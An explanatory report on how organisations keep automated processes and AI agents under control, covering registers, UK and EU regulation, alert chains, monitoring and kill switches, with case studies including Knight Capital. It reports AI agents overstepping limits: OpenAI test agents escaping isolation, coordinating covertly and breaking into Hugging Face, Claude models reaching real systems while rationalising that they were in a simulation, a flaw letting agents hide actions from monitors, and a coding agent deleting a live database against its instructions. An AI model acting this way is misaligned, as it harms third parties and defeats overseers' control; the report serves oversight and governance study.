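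Most of the available figures come from companies with something to sell. IBM reports from its own research that only 18 per cent of organisations keep a current and complete inventory of their agents. It also quotes Gartner, which sells advice to technology managers, as finding that 13 per cent believe they have the right governance for agents. Gartner's figure measures confidence, which may be misplaced. The 18 per cent may also be too high, since an organisation can't tell that its list is complete without checking it against another list.

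### Who answers for a process in law

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) summarises the duties that Article 26 of the EU's AI Act places on deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems in their work. A deployer must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, ensure that the input data are suitable, monitor the system, keep logs, and suspend the system if there is reason to think it poses a risk. These duties have been postponed, along with other rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

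Reed and colleagues read most of the duties as requirements to take care, but they read the duty to suspend as absolute. A deployer can hardly suspend a system it doesn't know it is running. The bank's script would probably fall outside the Act, because software that only follows a rule written by a person generally doesn't count as AI.

Data protection law is broader, since it covers any automated use of personal data. Reed and colleagues argue that by choosing to use an agent, an organisation decides how to process the data, and so is responsible for what the agent does with them.

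In UK financial regulation, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes the most senior people in a firm personally responsible for defined areas of its business. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can take action against that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. An orphaned script therefore still falls within some senior manager's area, even if that manager has never heard of it.

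In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice with AI. Some firms had deployed tools before deciding who was in charge of them, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). The examples create no new rules, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes that they cover AI that a supplier has embedded in another system. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises that the FCA will expect a firm to be able to explain who oversees its models day to day and who is ultimately accountable.

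Regulators are proposing to simplify the regime. National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026) explains that firms regulated only by the FCA would lose a role called "Other Overall Responsibility", which regulators think firms have overused as a catch-all. Firms would have to reassign its responsibilities, and areas that don't clearly belong to another role could be left with nobody responsible for them. For several other roles, firms would notify regulators of an appointment instead of seeking approval first. The people in those roles would keep the same personal duties, according to Legal 500's *Financial Conduct Authority And Prudential Regulation Authority Propose Significant Streamlining* (2026). The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the regulators intend any new rules to take effect in the second half of that year.

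### Registers as paperwork

A register is of little use to managers if its entries are incomplete. GAO found at least one fault in 62 of the IRS inventory's 126 entries. More than a quarter omitted the expected benefit. The team that maintained the inventory had lost over three-quarters of its staff, so in early 2025 it suspended its quality reviews and accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. Officials said they preferred a partial entry to none. This is reasonable, because an investigator can call the listed contact if that person has not left.

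Staff also have reasons to write down as little as possible. Reed and colleagues point out that careful monitoring produces evidence a regulator can use against the firm, while a firm that monitors little can plead ignorance. They warn that detailed legal requirements tend to become box-ticking. The Netherlands Court of Audit similarly found that government organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk.

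The best response is to make a process's permissions depend on its entry. The bank's login system could refuse any service account without a current entry and grant the others only the permissions listed in their entries. The owner would have to renew the entry every 90 days or the account would lose access. After the analyst left in March 2024, the next renewal request would have gone to her manager, who would have had to name a new owner or let the script stop. Either way, the bank would have dealt with the script before the codes changed in 2025. APRA found that many firms relied on written policies and checks after the fact, instead of technical restrictions, to control staff use of AI tools outside approved channels.

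A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) warns, in the context of cyberattacks, that revoking the credentials of service accounts may disrupt services customers rely on. With an orphaned process, the bank usually has time to be careful. It could suspend the account for an hour on a quiet weekday, with staff ready to restore it, and see who reports a problem. This test would miss a process that runs once a quarter, so the bank should check the account's history first.

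This kind of enforcement doesn't cover an agent that works through an employee's own login, or a feature inside a supplier's product. A login system that grants exactly the permissions listed in an entry ensures that field is correct, but it can't check the stated purpose. The IRS research tool might have needed the same data and permissions when other units began using it to choose real audits.

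## Warnings that do not reach someone who can decide

Even a process with a named owner can go wrong for weeks if the owner doesn't hear about it. A warning usually has to get through six steps. The system logs an event, and software picks it out and raises an alert. A person reads the alert, works out what it means, and escalates it to a manager with the authority to act. The manager then decides what to do.

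Suppose an agent at the imaginary bank starts copying customer files to an outside website one Friday night. The log might not cover uploads, or the agent might stay just below the alert threshold. The analyst on duty might have 200 other alerts to read, or might mistake the uploads for a backup. Her supervisor might be on holiday, and his deputy might decide to wait until Monday. If each of these six steps works nine times in ten, independently of the others, the warning leads to action only 53 per cent of the time.

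### What OpenAI's staff knew

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, and had turned off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

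The trouble began during training on 12 May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note for other agents on a shared internal service. OpenAI meant these agents to work alone, but others found the note, added their own, and used the service as a message board.

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The board stayed in use |
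| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and the board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that something had gained administrator-level control of the service | They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
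| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI told Hugging Face that the two incidents were probably connected |

By 8 July the agents had a new board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July and took some internal data and four private collections of code. Outside investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

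On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, the log was there, the tool raised an alert, and the people who read the alert discovered the message board. But they didn't treat it as a reason to stop. Their advice is easier to understand because an agent behaving like a hacker during a hacking test may seem to be doing its job. OpenAI now accepts that such behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents. A security engineer might see odd traffic from a test, while a researcher who studies how models misbehave would see agents cooperating when they should have been working alone.

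In July the responders repaired the fault they understood by blocking the known route to administrator access and removing the exposed passwords. Rebuilding the service also happened to wipe the board, which was the most visible sign of the other problem. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not know at the time that the board existed or why it mattered.

Each group of staff therefore knew part of what had happened. Anyone who had read all three reports on 6 July would have had good reason not to restart the tests the next day. All three concerned the same shared service, so even a simple incident record sorted by service might have brought them together.

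### Explanations and criticism

OpenAI accepted more blame in the shorter of the two documents it published on 26 August. There it wrote that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, whereas the technical report says only that they "could have". OpenAI says its monitors for reading models' written reasoning covered much of its training and most of its internal coding, but did not run on these tests. It attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. The combination may well have been rare, but staff had three chances to notice it in about six weeks.

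Forlini concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, Hugging Face had contained the attack, contacted the FBI and gone public before OpenAI realised what its agents had done. OpenAI said Reuters' account contained inaccuracies but did not answer when asked what they were.

In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Even if true, this doesn't answer the allegation about missed signs. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which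 it lost control of agents but had publicly reported only 27. No court has tested these allegations, and the figure of 80 incidents does not mean there were 80 successful attacks.

A lack of agreed rules might explain part of the difference. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that OpenAI said AI companies have no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. In an organisation without one, many staff can easily know about an incident without any of them thinking it is their job to report it.

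### Six runs out of 141,006

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all such tests that day, and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test attempts Anthropic examined, and four of the six affected the same organisation. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

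In Anthropic's case, the warning process failed at a much earlier stage than at OpenAI. The logs existed, but for up to three months no alert led anyone to read the right ones. Anthropic explained that it had told Claude it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests had left access open. It conceded that monitoring the logs in real time would have revealed the problem sooner.

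Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Reuters that it seemed "like they weren't even looking". Anthropic replied that it had real-time monitoring but had not applied it to these tests because of the misunderstanding. A manager who asked whether Anthropic monitored its models would truthfully have been told yes, but would have learned more by asking for a list of the tests the monitoring covered.

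The July search missed a fourth incident, which involved a single January run of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant records, and the agent overlooked a set of them. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. ITPro reports that the model tried to abandon its task during this run, but a fault in the test software stopped the command from working, and the model went on to break into an outside system. The failed command was an early sign of trouble, and it was in the log for about seven months before staff found it.

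Anthropic then ran a much wider search of roughly 481 million records. Software first picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers replayed parts of one incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly behaved as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. An investigator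 who accepts the software's own account of an event may treat a serious warning as a minor one.

### What a sample can find

Nobody can read all 141,006 runs, and a small random sample would probably miss the six bad ones. If staff read each run with a probability of 1 per cent, the chance that they miss all six is 0.99 to the sixth power, or about 94 per cent.

| Share of runs read | Approximate number read | Chance of including at least one of the six |
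| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% |
| 10% | 14,100 | 47% |
| 40% | 56,400 | 95% |

Even someone who read 40 per cent of the runs would have only a 14 per cent chance of seeing all three incidents, because two of them each happened in only one run. The reader would also have to recognise the trouble, which could be hard because each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work by the model and the important moment may take up a few lines.

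The same method would have worked well at OpenAI in July. There were 1,200 agents on the message board, so a 1 per cent sample would have included about 12 of them, and the chance of missing them all would have been less than one in 100,000. But somebody would have had to read the sample within two or three days, because the break-in began on 11 July. Random reading is therefore a good way to find common problems, as with the bank's sample of unread software changes, but a poor way to find a handful of disasters.

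To find rare problems, staff have to search for particular signs, such as internet access in a test that should have none. Such a search can cover everything, but it finds only what somebody thought to look for. Checking a sample of the records it excludes can still miss many serious cases. Anthropic's wider search excluded about 472 million records at the first stage. If someone read 10,000 of these at random and found nothing serious, they could be 95 per cent confident that the rate of serious cases was below about 3 in 10,000. The excluded records could still contain up to about 140,000 serious cases, though there is no reason to think that so many exist.

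### Alerts that people learn to dismiss

Monitoring everything creates the opposite difficulty, because even a monitor with low error rates can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose the imaginary bank's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A monitor that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless tasks raises 1,009 alerts a day, of which 1,000 are false. Checking the alerts at five minutes each would keep more than ten people busy all day.

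An analyst in this job clears about 111 false alarms for every real one. She will probably start to read faster and assume that the next alert is false too, which engineers call alert fatigue. The bank could set the monitor to flag fewer tasks, so that each day it catches 6 dangerous ones and wrongly flags only 50 harmless ones. The analyst could then take each of the 56 alerts seriously, but the bank would miss 4 dangerous tasks a day instead of 1.

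OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the alert in June and found its cause, so alert fatigue does not seem to explain what happened. Fewer false alarms might have given them more time to think, but they already knew the important facts. They needed to know what they were required to do about an unplanned message board among isolated agents.

### Trusting the automated reader

Organisations increasingly use AI to read logs and alerts, and people act on its summaries. This saves a lot of work, but it also tempts people to accept automated recommendations without checking them, which is known as automation bias. Anthropic's first count of three incidents depended on an AI agent's search, and the company published that count before anyone had found the missing records.

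A monitor can also wrongly accept a model's account of its situation. Anthropic tested a new set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, on its earlier incidents. They caught the others but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion. Anyone who read only the monitor's verdict would not have known about the evidence in the log. A separate set of monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

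In another Anthropic experiment, researchers showed single results from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier reasoning. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real than the model had been during the incident. The bank could apply this by having one monitor judge an agent's actions without seeing the agent's explanation of them, and by sending any disagreement between that monitor and the others to a person.

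Outside investigators have also had to rely on AI. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research received about 1,300 extremely long records from OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) acknowledge in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

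A monitor may also report no problems because it never received the evidence. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions out of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

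These cases show that people relied on automated readers that made mistakes, but not how often people approve a recommendation without reading it. The bank, for example, could measure this by adding 40 invented tasks to the analysts' queue, each clearly dangerous but marked "safe" by the monitor. If the analysts approve 30 of them, their approval adds much less protection than the records suggest.

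### Who may decide, and how soon

OpenAI's main remedy for its missed warnings is to decide more in advance. It is writing severity levels that define which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each requires. These behaviours include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which staff had seen by the end of June. OpenAI is also defining who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

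The bank's version might look like this.

| Level | Example | Who decides, and by when | If nobody decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | An agent repeats a failed search 50 times | The process's owner, within a week | The alert goes to the owner's deputy |
| Serious | An agent reads data outside its register entry | The owner or deputy, within four hours | The alert goes to the head of department |
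| Critical | An agent sends customer files outside the bank | The analyst on duty, within 30 minutes | Software pauses the agent |

The analyst can then pause an agent at three in the morning without first persuading a senior manager. A restart is less urgent, so the bank can reserve it for someone more senior who has read every earlier warning about the system. Such a rule could have changed what happened at OpenAI on 7 July.

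OpenAI now pages staff at any hour for its most severe alerts, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the usual burden of proof, where a worried employee has to show that something is wrong before anyone stops work. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if paged staff do not respond.

Whether such a rule makes sense depends on the quality of the alerts. If p is the chance that an alert is real, L the loss from letting a real problem run and C the cost of a needless pause, pausing is worthwhile when

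p × L > (1 − p) × C.

If a needless pause costs the bank £5,000 and a real leak costs £500,000, the bank should pause whenever the chance of a real leak is above about 1 per cent. With the stricter monitor, 6 of 56 alerts are real, or 11 per cent, so pausing for every unresolved alert is clearly right. With the looser one, only 9 of 1,009 are real, or 0.9 per cent, and pausing for all of them would cost slightly more than it saved. The 30-minute rule can therefore work only if the severity levels sort the alerts well.

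Applied literally, the rule would have paused the test on 27 June if OpenAI had treated that alert as severe. The responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so they could not have called the alert false. But staff under pressure to finish a test might start to use "false" to mean "not important", and the rule would then not constrain them.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate somewhat favours the monitors, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the incident. Paging the team earlier would have helped only if someone had acted on the warning, and the test had continued after OpenAI received an alert two weeks before the breach.

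### The new alerts in September

An incident on 20 September tested OpenAI's new arrangements. During training, an agent found a gap in its isolation and sent at least 20 questions to another company's chatbot, including one about the capital of France. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). A human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes of receiving it. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and it took more than two hours for someone to stop it by hand, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*.

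In one respect this was much better than in July, when OpenAI took about a week to discover the breach. But acknowledging an alert shows only that somebody has seen it. If the 30-minute rule applied, as it presumably should for an agent that had escaped onto the internet, staff missed the deadline by well over an hour. The reviewer may have assumed that the software had already stopped the run. A better alert system would require the reviewer to record a decision and keep paging people until the run had stopped.

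OpenAI then paused training with tools for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap, and decided not to resume training the model involved. This was the second such pause in a few months. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the first incident were not enough.

### Assessors inside the companies

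An outsider can notice a warning that insiders have got used to, if the company lets them see it. After the July incident, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate. Three researchers spent six days on its premises, and they and the company agreed that their work would not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. They could therefore examine what the agents did, but not why staff had let the tests continue.

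The researchers disclosed the scope and took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The researchers acknowledged that, while drafting the report, they had considered whether harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders. They stood by their conclusions, but investigators who depend on an invitation have a reason to soften their criticism.

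In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four groups. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

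Critics argue that this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company has the final say over much of what the assessors examine.

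The restriction on internal messages matters most for missed warnings. An assessor can use a model's logs to find out what an agent did in May, but can learn who heard about it and what they thought it meant only from staff and their messages. An assessor who sees only what the company selects may overlook the same problems the company does, as happened to the court overseeing the NSA.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes terms that give Apollo some protection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would at least know where information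 is missing.

Anthropic's agreement with METR about its own incidents seems broader in these respects. It covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides can agree to extend it.

### The auditors promised under the White House accord

On 29 September, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets out four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it again. An independent board committee should then receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they find. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord is voluntary and creates no new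 legal requirements.

The fourth layer could help with missed warnings, because it lets an auditor bypass the managers whose decisions are in question. But the accord names no common auditor and specifies no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The companies will therefore choose their own auditors, some of whom may start work before the standards exist.

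An auditor could check the whole chain without waiting for a detailed standard. At the bank, she might have a harmless test agent send a file of invented customers to an outside address on a Friday night, and tell only the board committee. She would record when the alert appeared, who read it, whom that person called and when somebody paused the agent. She could also pick 20 old alerts that staff had closed, and ask the managers in charge of the affected systems whether they had heard of those alerts.

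## Stopping an automated process in time

Even when a warning reaches a manager with the authority to act, the process goes on doing damage until somebody stops it. A rough estimate of the damage is

damage ≈ r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃),

where r is the harm per minute, t₁ the time until somebody notices, t₂ the time until somebody decides to stop the process, and t₃ the time the stop takes to work. The last of these depends on the stop mechanism, a tested way to halt a running process, often called a kill switch.

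Suppose a program at the imaginary bank starts paying invoices twice and loses £2,000 a minute. Staff notice after 10 minutes, spend 20 minutes looking for a manager who is allowed to switch the program off, and take another 5 minutes to do it, so the bank loses £70,000. A monitor that halved the time to notice would save £10,000. Replacing the search for a manager with a decision by the analyst on duty within 2 minutes would save £36,000.

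### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The best account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It had once used a function called Power Peg, which Knight abandoned in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had traded enough shares to fill the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg, which no longer detected when an order was complete.

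In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would open on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. When flagged orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg.

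The old code turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or nearly 19,000 for each order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that these orders were complete, but it didn't pass this on to the router.

Knight could have caught the mistake before trading began. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

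Senior staff at Knight noticed at the market opening that unexplained positions were building up in one account. Knight then spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. The cause was harder to find because the account held positions from several sources. Knight had also given its technology staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

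Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This restored the old version, which had been harmless only while no orders carried the flag. Flagged orders then set off Power Peg on those servers too. Disconnecting the router would have been safer than a rollback, because staff could have done it without knowing what was wrong.

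### What a five-minute stop would have saved

Knight lost about $10.2 million a minute on average. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to $51 million and saved about $409 million.

But the rate was probably not constant. It must have risen when the failed repair spread the fault to more servers, so the first five minutes may have cost less than $51 million. The loss also depended on how hard it was to get rid of the unwanted shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. The more shares a firm has to unload, the further it moves the price against itself. If the loss on each share grows in proportion to the size of the position, the total grows with the square of the time, and a five-minute stop would have cost

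$460 million × (5 ÷ 45)² ≈ $5.7 million.

Both figures are only illustrations, but they show that the simple formula can be wrong by a factor of nine. The formula also leaves out any harm after the process stops, when Knight still held billions of dollars of shares whose price could move. It leaves out losses to anyone other than Knight, too. In 37 stocks, Knight made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10 per cent, so other investors traded at the wrong price.

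The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight's parent company merged with a competitor the following July.

### Limits that act without a person

Knight had a limit that could have prevented nearly all of this. The account where the positions piled up was supposed to hold no more than $2 million, but the unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion. At the average rate they grew, they would have passed the limit in less than a second. Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Its main risk-monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to know them.

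An automatic limit changes the arithmetic, because the damage no longer depends on how quickly people respond.

| Limit | Example at the imaginary bank | Effect on the damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap | An agent can refund at most £5,000 a day | A day's loss cannot exceed £5,000 |
| Expiring permission | An agent's access to customer files ends after an hour | Harm through that access ends within the hour, even if nobody notices |
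| Staged release | A new fraud model scores 1 per cent of payments on its first day | Harm per minute is about a hundredth of what it would be |
| Automatic halt | Software suspends the payments program if it pays more invoices than it received | Nobody has to decide |

The automatic halt in the table resembles a control that the SEC found missing at Knight, which did not compare the orders leaving its router with those that had entered it. Such a check works even if nobody knows about Power Peg.

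Knight released its new code in stages, on a few servers at a time from 27 July. This gave little protection, presumably because no order used the code until the exchange's programme opened, when all eight servers went live together. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) describes a better method: firms send small pilot trades to the real market and examine the results closely. Knight would have found the fault if it had sent a pilot order through each server, but a single order through a server chosen at random would have had only a one in eight chance of finding it.

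### What trading rules require

US law already required automatic limits before Knight's accident. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, and it applied to Knight from July 2011. The rule requires a broker with direct market access to have controls that block orders above a preset credit or capital threshold, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

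Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks had lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices from test data, and Knight had repaired only the system involved. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, but it did not certify that the firm's controls complied. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

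The main EU standard, RTS 6, is set out in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). It requires firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all their unexecuted orders on every exchange at once. This would have stopped Knight's router from completing further trades but would not have undone the trades already made.

RTS 6 also requires firms to apply five controls to orders before sending them, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. The controls limit each order's price, value and volume, the number of messages a firm sends, and how often a strategy may execute. The limits on value and volume would have done little at Knight, whose 4 million trades averaged about 100 shares each. The last two controls could have worked, because they count orders instead of checking each one separately.

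ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader but let the order through on confirmation. Firms must have hard blocks, and traders must not get around them by splitting a large order into small ones. A firm should consider retesting an algorithm after changing a threshold or the kill switch, or after retraining a machine-learning component. It should also watch for small recalibrations that add up to a large change.

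*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to limit how many orders each member can send per second, which gives some protection if a firm's own controls fail.

Recent inspections suggest that most firms have the controls but that some manage them poorly. ESMA's briefing draws on a 2024 review by EU supervisors, which followed a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022. Most firms had built the required controls into their trading, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". The FCA looked at ten UK firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. At some, however, it was unclear who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand well how the controls worked. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) discloses that it required two firms to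 formally attest to their progress. The FCA relied on firms' self-assessments, data and meetings, which are weaker evidence than triggering a limit to see whether the orders stop.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment. Its login details didn't match, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.

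The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS. Crane writes that the agent searched for a token, a code that works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. The company had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also gave permission to delete anything in the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider. With a single command that took nine seconds, the agent deleted the storage volume that held both the live data and its backups. The newest backup Crane could still restore was three months old.

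The next day was a Saturday, and rental firms had customers at the counter but no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

The startup eventually got all its data back. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Early reports that treat three months of data as permanently lost, such as Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, are therefore out of date. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports a case that July in which Claude Opus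 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens. Abdelwahab replies that tokens with narrower access existed, but concedes that Railway's design did not make this choice obvious and that the easiest option gave too much access. Each has a reason to blame the other, since Crane had consulted lawyers and Railway has a product to sell. They agree on the most important facts, that the token was far too powerful and that the command took effect immediately.

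Nobody could have noticed the deletion, decided to stop it and acted within nine seconds. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but there was no such period when a program sent the command directly. Railway has since applied the 48-hour period to both. That would have been enough time for PocketOS, which noticed the deletion at once, but it would help less with an old archive that nobody opens for a month.

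The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Afterwards it listed the rules it had broken, in a message that many newspapers quoted as a confession. The message is weak evidence of why the agent acted, but it confirms that the rules were in its instructions and did not stop it. A token that could only manage web addresses would have prevented the damage.

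### Why a stop may fail

PocketOS could not have stopped an action that was already complete. Other stops fail because they interrupt an action halfway. The bank might halt a transfer program after it has taken £500 from one account but before it has paid the money into another. If staff then restart the program from the beginning, it may take the £500 again. The program needs to record each completed step so that staff can finish or reverse the interrupted transfer.

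Closing an agent's window also doesn't stop copies it has started as helpers or a job it has scheduled for midnight. Cancelling the credentials that the copies share is often quicker than finding each one, and the NSA cut off forgotten tools this way in 2009. But this would not have stopped the PocketOS agent, which was using a token nobody had given it. The bank would also have to block the agent's access to the network. Stopping a self-modifying agent doesn't undo the changes it has made to its notes and tools.

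Sometimes the stop mechanism itself doesn't work, as happened with OpenAI's training run in September 2026. When a firm rents an algorithm from an outside supplier, ESMA expects the contract to let the firm suspend it without the supplier's consent, since losses can continue while the firm telephones for permission.

The hardest processes to stop are those that other systems depend on. No payment clears without the bank's fraud model, for example, so the bank needs a simpler substitute to switch to. It could let payments under £100 through and hold larger ones for a fixed set of checks. This would miss some fraud, but customers could still buy petrol. The bank should regularly switch a small share of real payments to the substitute, because one that nobody has used for three years may have stopped working, much as Power Peg had.

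### Rules that take account of earlier steps

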